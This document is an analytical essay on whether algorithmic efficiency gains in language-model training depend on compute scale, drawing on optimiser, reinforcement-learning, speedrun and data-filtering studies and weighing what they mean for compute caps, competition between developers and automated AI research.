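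*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes one way that Muon's gain could fade in larger models. Muon's approximation works poorly for directions in which the averaged gradient is very weak. In models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gradient in these directions weakened as the models grew, in some late layers almost in proportion to model size. An approximation tuned on small models would therefore fail in those layers at the largest scales. Developers can correct this with more rounds of multiplication or better coefficients, and the Chinese company DeepSeek uses a more accurate version of the approximation in its V4 model.

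The saving in FLOP also differs from the saving in time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the optimisers on Transformers of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters for image-like data. Muon kept its advantage per step at all four sizes, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time because its steps were faster. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports a similar reversal for small language models. Muon performed better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW performed better when they were compared on time, in a test where the standard Muon code took up more than half of training time.

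These results suggest that Muon's saving is modest, perhaps 1.2–1.5×, and stays roughly constant as models grow, but only if developers adjust its settings correctly. That would make Muon a scale-invariant innovation, like the switch from SGD to AdamW in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. However, the evidence comes from models much smaller than the largest ones.

The dispute over Muon also bears on the LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues held most of its settings fixed as it grew. When Qiu and colleagues left settings unadjusted, a 1.4× advantage disappeared over roughly a 50-fold increase in compute, a loss of about 1.2× for each tenfold increase. If the LSTM's fixed settings caused an equal loss, they would explain about 30% of the growth in the Transformer's advantage on a log scale, so they would have to be considerably worse to explain all of it.

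### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may depend more strongly on scale than either of these innovations. In the version that produced reasoning models, a language model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that makes 64 attempts at each problem, with a 1% chance of success each time, will solve about 47% of the problems at least once. With a 0.01% chance, it will solve only about 0.6%, and almost all of the compute will be wasted.

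Forethought argues that, because of this dependence on early success, reinforcement learning works badly or not at all below a certain scale. It also cites reports that small models learn a narrower range of behaviour and level off at much lower performance than larger models trained for longer. A lower plateau is more serious than slow learning because further reinforcement learning cannot close the gap.

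Nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning as a function of compute. Epoch AI's estimate of about 10× for reasoning training came from large commercial models, so it doesn't show how much small ones gain. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, after choices about data and earlier stages that also affect the result. Its main benefit may also be helping models with unfamiliar problems, and Forethought knows of no agreed measure for that. Forethought would be surprised if the gain did not depend on scale at all, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

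It is also unclear how to count the gain. If reinforcement learning adds little to a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP but much to one trained with 10²⁵, its value grows with pre-training compute. But distillation can transfer some of the benefit to small models, so a technique that works only at large scale can later help developers with small budgets.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a much more detailed record of small improvements. In this public contest, volunteers race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The rules allow the model about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each record comes with its code and training log. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes over 82 records, a 33-fold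 speed-up.

On average, each record made training only about 4.4% faster than the last. METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's review that every 1% of improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. The broad-gains account predicts this pattern, but the records varied in size, with a modest number of larger steps among many small ones.

In 2026, Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the study of LSTMs and Transformers, analysed the contest in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, using AI models to classify the records and estimate each one's training FLOP. Changes to the architecture, such as new activation functions and shortcut connections between layers, contributed most. Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1×, probably because the starting program was already highly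 optimised. Gundlach roughly estimates that better hardware use contributed 2.25× from 2019 to 2024, before the contest.

Gundlach puts algorithmic progress in the speedrun at about 1.6× a year, based on a saving of roughly 30× over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. The contest began only in 2024, and over its roughly two years the same saving comes to more than 5× a year. The longer period is better for a history of the field because the starting model was close to GPT-2 and contestants could use techniques that other researchers had developed since its release. But contestants also made new discoveries during the contest, and the calculation treats these as if they had arrived steadily since 2019.

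The speedrun rate of 1.6× a year is almost identical to the 1.58× a year implied by Gundlach and colleagues' 155× total for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. It is weak confirmation because the two rates cover different innovations. Most of the 1.58× comes from replacing the LSTM, while every speedrun model is a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply a total gain of 2.85×, and the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. To explain the gap, Gundlach suggests that the experiments missed some innovations and that speedrun contestants tuned their methods to the benchmark.

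### Gains that hold at one size

The contest also has a medium track, which uses a model with about 350 million parameters. Gains there have been similar to those in the small track, though slightly smaller. Most came at once, when a contestant applied the small track's accumulated methods to the larger model. Gundlach also compares training curves for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and again finds similar gains, slightly larger at smaller scales. No speedrun innovation clearly becomes more valuable with scale.

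The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is more informative than the medium track. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the medium model needs about eight times as much compute as the small one. With that increase, an advantage that grew like the Transformer's would become 1.8 times larger. One that grew like the saving from a mixture of experts would become only 1.2 times larger, which a noisy comparison could miss. At 1.5 billion parameters, those factors rise to about 4 and 1.7. The combined speedrun methods therefore do not have an advantage that grows like the Transformer's, but the gains from one scale-dependent method could still be hidden by others that lose value as models grow.

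Some methods probably do lose value at larger scales. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to scale. Zachary Brown, a colleague of Gundlach's, calls improvements that work only at a particular size "scale-specific". For example, a learning-rate adjustment might help only a 124-million-parameter model that trains for two minutes. Such a gain does not grow or shrink steadily with compute, so a scaling exponent describes it poorly. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments probably did not include such gains because they tested innovations that the field had kept using as models grew.

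The speedrun cannot identify innovations that help only in larger runs. A contestant who invented something like method Y in the toy example would see only its value at the contest's size, and would have no reason to submit it if it made a small model slower. The contest also holds the training data constant, so it doesn't test the explanation that progress comes from better data.

Progress in the speedrun may even make scale-dependent methods harder to find. Companies have combined better algorithms with growing budgets, but the speedrun's target is fixed, so each record lowers the compute needed to reach it. That compute has fallen about 30-fold since 2024. A method whose saving doubles with each tenfold increase in compute would have lost almost two-thirds of its advantage over that time, while tricks that help very short runs would have become more attractive.

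## Experiments on training data

The speedrun and the experiments with LSTMs held the training text fixed, so neither could test Beren Millidge's claim that better data explains most of the gain. Millidge made the claim in August 2025 and based it mainly on experience in the field.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, released about two years later. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Nobody releases a new design trained on an old dataset, so observers can easily mistake a gain from data for a gain from design. Millidge still counts reinforcement learning as a real algorithmic breakthrough, though one that depends heavily on data.

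The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't hold compute fixed, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text. Spending figures are even weaker evidence, because they don't measure how much compute the spending saved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Sceptics reply that AI companies seem to spend much more on researchers and experiments.

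### What counts as data

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts the improvements into five groups:

| Group | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architectures, optimisers | The Transformer, plus probably under 10× since 2018 |
| Longer passages | Forms of attention that need less memory | Important, but no figure |
| Fitting software to hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Large at first, then limited by a ceiling |
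| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, filtering | No general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images | Not measurable as efficiency |

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program for training small language models. A model trained with it for $73 matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold saving could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning algorithms, 2.5× better software and 8× better data. These are guesses that have to multiply to 600, so if learning algorithms contributed 10× and hardware and software stayed the same, data would contribute only 4×.

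One commenter objected to grouping synthetic text with data, because better synthetic text comes from better algorithms. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself, and most people would call that an algorithmic advance. Reinforcement learning also needs both a method and a supply of problems, and neither helps much without the other, so there is no unique way to divide the gains between them.

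*The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) instead treats reinforcement learning as a way to produce data, since the model's correct answers become training text. Both descriptions fit the same procedure, so whether "most progress is data progress" is true can depend on how reinforcement learning is labeled. The claim is easier to test on human-written web pages, where researchers can change which text they select without changing the training method.

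Published models seldom allow a test that separates the effect of training data from the effect of methods. In the HellaSwag comparison of three model families, the most efficient family was also the oldest, DeepMind's Gopher. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books, but undisclosed methods could also explain its efficiency. Because the data and the methods both differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

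### Seven recipes and seven collections of text

Millidge had suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Two researchers published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe (the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and similar choices) and one public text corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages.

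They trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and passage length. For each combination, they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest held-out loss on its own corpus. To compare models trained on different corpora, they used OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one saved 12.0× in compute, or 1.51× a year, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one saved 3.7×, or 1.24× a year. The recipe figure is close to that of Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments used different methods and imply about 1.3× a year between 2019 and 2023.

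The experiment probably understates the gains from work on models. It starts two years after the Transformer appeared, and because the researchers chose the best model size for every combination, it leaves out the gains from switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. Several features of recent recipes keep very large runs stable or make generating answers more efficient, neither of which helps at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two researchers think the main benefit of model research was making larger compute budgets usable. They tuned mainly the learning rate, and say the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars indicate.

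The data result depends on the tests used. The Pile is newer and much larger than OpenWebText, but it did worse. It includes patents, computer code, legal opinions and medical papers, which may help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The corpora could have ranked differently on programming tests.

The experiment also leaves out much of what Millidge had in mind, including methods for generating synthetic text and newly commissioned expert writing. Most of its corpora are different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the 12× figure is evidence that developers got much better at extracting and choosing web text.

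### Why the savings did not multiply

The researchers measured a joint gain from recipe and corpus of 1.57× a year, which compounds to 15× over six years. If the two savings were independent, the 2025 recipe and corpus together would save 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. Even the upper end of the researchers' interval, 1.65× a year, compounds to 20×.

Yet they also report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They fitted a model to the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and another for each corpus. This model explained 88% of the variation.

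Both results can hold because explaining most of the variation is an easy test to pass. Suppose that ten times the compute always adds 5 points to a score. Savings of 12×, 3.7× and 15× then correspond to these gains over the 2019 pair:

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 0 | 5.4 |
| 2025 recipe | 2.8 | 5.9 |

With independent gains, the last entry would be 8.2. It falls short by 2.3 points, which is worth a factor of three in compute. But the best additive model still explains 94% of the variation in this table, because most of the variation is the difference between the two corpora. An additive share of 88% is therefore compatible with a large overlap between the gains. (The real figure also comes from a single run of each combination, so some of the other 12% is noise.)

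The overlap affects how much credit data should get. If the researchers measured each separate saving with the other component at its 2019 version, the new recipe would add only about 1.25× for a developer who already has the new corpus, and the new corpus would add about 4× for one who already has the new recipe. On a log scale, data's share of the joint 15× saving would be more than half either way, at 92% if the corpus changes first and 52% if the recipe does.

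It isn't clear why the gains overlap. The improvements may partly fix the same weaknesses, as the components of a Transformer seem to do. The small scale could also contribute. For a 44× saving, the 2025 pair would have to match the 2019 pair's performance at 10¹⁹ FLOP using only 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Models trained with so little compute may do too badly on the tests for either improvement to have its full effect.

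### Better data in larger runs

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared corpora at budgets up to about a thousand times larger. They fixed the training recipe at each of five scales and varied only the text. Their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam and duplicates, then used a simple classifier to keep the best tenth of the remaining documents.

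They measured performance with CORE, an average of 22 tests on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The models in this table have about 7 billion parameters:

| Corpus | CORE after 138 billion tokens | CORE after 276 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 | – |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 | – |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 | 48.9 |

Doubling the amount of training added 3.2 points with FineWeb-Edu and 4.8 with DCLM-Baseline. At those rates, closing the 9.9-point gap between C4 and DCLM-Baseline through longer training would take two to three doublings, or roughly 4–8× the compute. These runs used 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so better data still saved a lot of compute at more than 500 times the largest budget in the recipe-and-corpus experiment.

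The better-known comparisons with Meta's models are less controlled. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 5 points higher than Llama 2 7B on MMLU with a seventh of the compute, though the two scored about the same on CORE. A model trained for longer came within 3 points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the most efficient amount for its size, so part of the 6.6× difference does not come from better text.

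The classifier also favoured text that resembles the tests. Li and colleagues trained it to recognise instruction-and-answer examples and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. This gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when they used Wikipedia for the examples of good writing. Memorised test questions probably do not explain the high scores, because removing the overlaps they detected with MMLU and HellaSwag did not lower the results on either test. Some of the gain could still come from a general resemblance between the training text and the tests.

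Li and colleagues found that the ranking of ten corpora was similar at different scales. The correlation between scores at 412 million parameters and at 7 billion was 0.84. Small experiments can therefore help a developer choose a corpus, but a stable ranking does not show whether the compute saved by using a better corpus grows or shrinks with scale.

### When filtering stops helping

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the benefit of filtering can disappear. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained increasingly large models for increasingly long periods, repeating the text as needed, and measured the average loss on three cleaner collections. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six when compute was low, but the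 best at the highest compute tested.

Scarcity explains much of this. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, and a large model learns less from each pass when it trains on the same text many times. The unfiltered sample contains worse pages but much more to learn. Mohri and colleagues checked whether extreme scarcity was the whole explanation by giving the strictest filter about seven times more text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results in the largest runs.

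Model size mattered too. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on data from the looser filters. But when Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it had without them, perhaps because it could still learn which words tend to occur together.

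For a fixed pool of text, the compute-equivalent gain from filtering shrinks as budgets grow and eventually drops below 1, whereas the Transformer's gain grows with scale. But the budget at which filtering stops helping rises quickly with the size of the pool. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to overtake the RefinedWeb filter, three passes at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion.

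From crossing points like these, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. This estimate extrapolates from pools 24,000 times smaller, and it is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give for the largest current runs. The finding therefore gives no reason to doubt that filtering saved a lot of compute between 2019 and 2025, but it does make it risky to assume that a 12× saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP applies to the largest runs. Mohri and colleagues also trained only dense models, without synthetic text or later stages of training.

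### How much of GPT-2's inefficiency was bad text?

Karpathy's re-creations of GPT-2 give another estimate. OpenAI never published the full details, but Karpathy says the largest GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens. He matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took fewer than 10 billion. Gundlach reads these results as savings of 3–4× for the largest model and about 10× for the smallest.

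Only part of that comes from better pages. GPT-2's corpus held only about 11 billion tokens, so OpenAI must have trained on it roughly ten times, while the re-creations generally used each page once. Training the smallest GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens would also have been far more than was efficient for its size. Gundlach estimates that better text, with the amount held fixed, saved 2–4×, and concludes that developers gained a good deal from learning how to use data. OpenAI could have avoided much of the waste by collecting more pages of the same quality.

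Repetition cannot explain the 12× from the recipe-and-corpus experiment in the same way, because a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter trains on about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. The gap between 12× and 2–4× could come from the later corpus, the different tests or the smaller budget. All these estimates are rough, and Gundlach acknowledges that the assumed number of passes could be wrong by a factor of three.

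HellaSwag is also only one test, and FineWeb-Edu may resemble it more than GPT-2's corpus did. Gundlach finds the data account more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

### Matching the text to the test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence on the test directly in *Advancement or Acceleration*. They distinguish data that lets a model reach the same performance sooner from data that improves its final performance. In their theory, choosing data can improve final performance only if the original training text differs from the target in a way that the choice can correct. Otherwise, the advantage fades as training continues.

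One experiment used models with 160 million parameters, trained on seven kinds of text, such as books, code and web pages. When the test weighted all seven equally, an equal mixture was hard to beat. One method for choosing the proportions led by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through training, but the lead disappeared by the end. When one kind of web text was removed from training and used as the test, every such method beat the equal mixture, lowering perplexity from 49 to about 40 or 41, and the lead persisted through the longest runs.

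However, the gain was smaller in a larger model. At 1.1 billion parameters, the best-studied method lowered perplexity from 40.0 to 34.7. This reduced loss by 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the small model.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the pool of mathematical web pages the same and changed only the target that a method called BLADE used to select pages from it. When the target was more pages of the same kind, BLADE raised the average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, from 17.2 to 17.5. When the target was worked mathematics problems, BLADE selected different pages and the score rose to 31.3.

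This makes a single compute-equivalent gain for "better data" hard to defend. If the old corpus would eventually give the same result, the compute saving shrinks towards zero as training compute grows. If the old corpus leads to a worse final performance, the saving is infinite at scores it can never reach. Benchmarks that differ a lot from ordinary web pages should therefore show the largest gains from data, which fits the faster progress researchers find on some reasoning and mathematics tests.

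### Why loss misses most of the gain

A model has lower loss on a fixed text when its training data resembles that text. Suppose a developer replaces a tenth of a model's web pages with worked mathematics problems. The model may get much better at mathematics, but its loss on Wikipedia barely changes because Wikipedia contains few such problems. The loss may even rise, because the model has trained on less ordinary prose. Adding more encyclopaedia articles would lower the loss without improving the model's mathematics.

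Experiments on architecture avoid this difficulty by holding the training text constant, so better data could not contribute to the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Ho and colleagues compared models trained on different texts, but they measured loss on Wikipedia and similar material, so their estimate includes some improvements in data and misses most of the kind that Millidge describes.

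The 12× from data is therefore not a share of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, and it can't account for the gap that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained. Some readers had attributed that gap to data. Fogelson, one of the co-authors, replied that they had never claimed this and that a gain calculated from loss does not explain improvements in capability more broadly.

OpenAI's models show how far loss and ability can diverge. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on a private test text of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models, and argues that loss has tracked the appearance of new abilities. But Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, even though they were released almost three years apart. Over that period OpenAI's models improved greatly at mathematics and programming,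 mostly through reasoning and other training after the main run. Loss alone would have suggested hardly any progress. A change of tokenizer makes the comparison inexact, and loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3.

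## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasters extend one trend for training compute and another for algorithmic efficiency, then multiply the two to get effective compute. While both trends continue, the forecast can be correct whether the efficiency gains were scale-dependent or broad. The two explanations lead to different forecasts once compute and research stop growing together, for example because the money for larger data centres runs out, or because AI systems speed up research while chips stay scarce.

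### If compute stops growing

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, 88% of the gain came from innovations that save more in larger runs. They infer that much of what looked like steady invention depended on growing compute budgets. If budgets stopped growing, existing methods would save as much as they do now, but no more. Further progress would have to come from new methods or better data.

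*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises Gundlach and colleagues' results as progress of 2.5× a year at the largest compute budgets and 1.5× a year at small ones. If budgets freeze for five years, a forecaster who expects 3× a year regardless of compute predicts a 243-fold gain in efficiency, while one who expects 1.5× predicts less than 8-fold. Even 1.5× may be too high, because most of it comes from replacing the LSTM, which developers cannot do again.

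Cunningham and colleagues use a small model to show how a forecaster could make this mistake. Researchers usually assume that

C = A × T

where C is capability (not compute, as in earlier formulas), A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Nobody observes A directly, so they calculate it as C/T. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues propose

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms now help only if there is enough compute to use them. In the following invented history, researchers double A every year, while compute quadruples for three years and then stalls:

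| Year | Compute T | Algorithms A | Capability C | Measured efficiency C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2,000 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4,000 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 8,000 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 16,000 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 5 | 64 | 32,000 | 4,096 | 64 |

An analyst who assumes the first formula would measure algorithmic progress of 4× a year until year 3 and none afterwards. Researchers kept inventing algorithms at the same pace, but after year 3 they didn't have enough compute to benefit from the new ones.

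Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues have "conclusively" shown the first formula to be wrong. That claim is too strong, because the LSTM results depend heavily on tuning and extrapolation. The second formula also implies much less progress than the measured curves, which show that new methods still save some compute at a fixed budget.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Growing compute may have led researchers to find methods that favour large runs. A company that expects ten times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that size, and it can soon test them. If compute were permanently scarce, nobody would gain much from such methods or be able to check that they worked. Researchers would instead look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some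 extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that research moves towards whatever is currently most profitable.

If this is right, the past share of scale-dependent gains is a poor guide to progress under flat budgets. The NanoGPT speedrun gives the idea some support, because its contestants cut the compute for a fixed target about 30-fold in two years with no prospect of a larger budget. But they borrowed many techniques that companies had developed on growing budgets. A better test would be a field that had already used the known techniques and then spent several years at a fixed budget, but no such record exists for language models.

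### Methods that only large runs reveal

Forethought adds that the supply of discoverable methods may change with compute. It suggests that each level of compute opens a new set of possible improvements, which researchers gradually explore as more of them can do runs of that size. On this view, when compute budgets grow, researchers reach a new set before they have exhausted the old one.

Larger runs could also make good ideas easier to recognise. A new method usually has to beat one that researchers have tuned for years, so at a small scale a promising method can lose simply because its first version is badly built. If its advantage grows with compute, even a badly built version will win at a large enough scale. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. A badly built one might then be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the difference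 would still be obvious.

Past rates of algorithmic progress could therefore mislead forecasters in either direction. Progress at a fixed compute budget was slower than the headline figures, which is a reason to expect less from research done without more compute. But rates measured at 10¹⁸ FLOP may be a poor guide to research at 10²⁷ FLOP, where the available methods could be much better or much worse. Forethought leans towards better, because large systems can be organised in more ways than small ones, just as 10,000 people can be organised in more ways than ten.

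That comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. Language models have had only a few large scale-dependent gains, far too few to estimate how much future ones will add. The argument justifies widening a forecast's interval, but not moving its centre. It also does little to help predict when gains will come, since a delayed discovery may have a larger effect when it arrives. A method that would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 today could cut it by a factor of 100 if researchers first used it in much larger runs.

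### Do small developers fall behind?

Every developer can already use a Transformer and divide compute sensibly between parameters and data, so the old gap between small and large runs matters less for competition today than whether newer methods also favour large budgets. If the savings from mixtures of experts grow at the measured rates, a developer with a thousandth of a leader's budget would get between half and two-thirds of the leader's saving, compared with about a seventh for an innovation like the Transformer.

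Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether such developers eventually catch up. They compare a leader whose spending grows exponentially with a developer whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so both have growing effective compute, but the leader's grows faster. Let P be performance as a function of effective compute, and let the two budgets grow by factors of b and a each year, with b larger than a. The small developer catches up if

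P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

approaches zero as the number of years t increases, where C₀ is the starting compute.

The gap between the two developers always closes when P has an upper limit, as a benchmark score does, because both eventually get close to 100%. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some technical conditions. METR's time horizon seems to grow roughly as a power of compute, which is much faster, so the leader's advantage on that measure would keep growing.

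Both kinds of measure can describe the same model. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI system's work after every few hours' worth of tasks and wants it to be correct, so a larger model helps little once the success rate is close to 100%. The other wants the system to work alone for as long as possible and will keep benefiting from larger models.

Fogelson and colleagues note that scale-dependent progress would not change which measures converge. It makes the leader's effective compute grow faster, but the formulas already allow for any two exponential rates. This is true in the long run, but the delay could be large enough to matter. Suppose that chips improve 1.4× a year for the same price, the leader's spending triples each year, and better methods save the leader another 3×. Suppose also that reducible loss falls as effective compute to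 the power 0.15, and that both developers start level. The small developer gets the full 3× saving in one case and only 1.5× in the other:

| | Small developer gets 3× a year | Small developer gets 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the leader's effective compute | 12.6× a year | 12.6× a year |
| Growth in the small developer's | 4.2× a year | 2.1× a year |
| Largest gap, as a share of starting reducible loss | 21%, after 3.4 years | 43%, after 4.6 years |
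| Time until the gap falls to 10% | 10 years | 21 years |

The gap closes in both cases, but scale dependence doubles both its size and the time it takes to shrink. Under scale dependence, a government planning for the next decade would see nearly permanent concentration, even though the small developer eventually catches up.

Other forces could outweigh this effect. Small developers can catch up faster by distilling leaders' models, though leaders can slow them down by keeping their best methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same algorithmic progress, and acknowledge that secrecy could slow convergence considerably.

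### How long a limit on training compute would last

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which governments forbid training runs above a compute threshold, move large collections of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would weaken the threshold. Algorithmic progress erodes this regime because developers could eventually train a dangerous model below the threshold on monitored chips, or on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

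Barnett cites estimates of 3× to 60× a year but does not discuss whether the savings depend on scale. Forethought argues that if most of them do, a cap on training runs would last longer than such figures imply, and governments would have less need to restrict research as well. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how long it would take, at various constant rates, for a capability that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP to come within that limit:

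| Saving per year | Time until 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11.4 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years |

The 60× estimate is probably the wrong one to use here, because it describes catching up with capabilities that another developer has already reached, often with the help of distillation. The regime is supposed to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, so developers would have none to learn from. They could still distil the permitted models that existed before the cap, and might quickly get back to those models' level. Going beyond it would require progress at a fixed budget.

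The 1.5× estimate could also be wrong. It comes from runs a million times smaller than the cap, and nobody has measured progress at a fixed 10²⁴ FLOP. It also leaves out most of the gains from better data and from training after the main run, which may continue even when budgets are flat. Scale dependence is therefore a reason to expect a cap to stay effective for longer, but it doesn't justify leaving the cap unchanged for a decade.

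Barnett thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That conclusion depends heavily on fast algorithmic progress. If algorithms became 1.5× more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by only a third annually. But a government that sets the threshold close to the dangerous level has little room for error at any of these rates.

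Scale dependence makes it harder to slow algorithmic progress while compute grows. A proposal called *AI 2040* would attempt this, letting the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought doubts that this would work, because each increase in compute would make existing methods more valuable and new ones easier to notice. Limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress, but limiting research would do much less to offset growing compute.

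Fogelson and colleagues argue that, for capabilities with an upper limit, export controls on chips delay a rival but do not hold it back permanently. Many dangerous uses may have such a limit, because the harm begins once a model can guide a novice through a task, and further improvement adds little. Controls could maintain a lasting gap where harms have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hack at once.

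### Automated research on fixed compute

If AI systems did most AI research, each improvement could produce better AI researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it is rapid and doesn't require more chips. Many models of it depend on the returns to research. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles compute efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. Progress can accelerate without outside help if the returns are above 1, but it gradually slows if they are below 1.

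Epoch AI's Anson Ho makes two corrections that change these models' estimates of the returns to research in opposite directions. Earlier estimates assumed that compute requirements fell 3× a year. Ho guesses 10×, which would mean that the same research effort produced much more progress. However, the models also count gains from using old inventions in larger training runs as returns to research. Correcting for that lowers the estimated returns, perhaps by a lot.

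Ho expects the first correction to raise the estimated returns several-fold. But if research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, going from a yearly saving of 3× to one of 10× raises the estimate only about 2.1-fold, because the returns depend on the logarithm of the saving.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a formula that shows how much the two corrections matter. For progress to sustain its own acceleration,

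returns to research × r × c > 1

Here r is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate c at 6.5. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow 3× a year, so the returns are 1. Each point on the index would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

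Anthropic staff reported in April 2026 that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before such help had clearly measurable benefits. A fourfold increase over those 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on this calculation the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

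Replacing only the rate of algorithmic progress in their formula gives very different thresholds:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Returns to research | Required gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (largest runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
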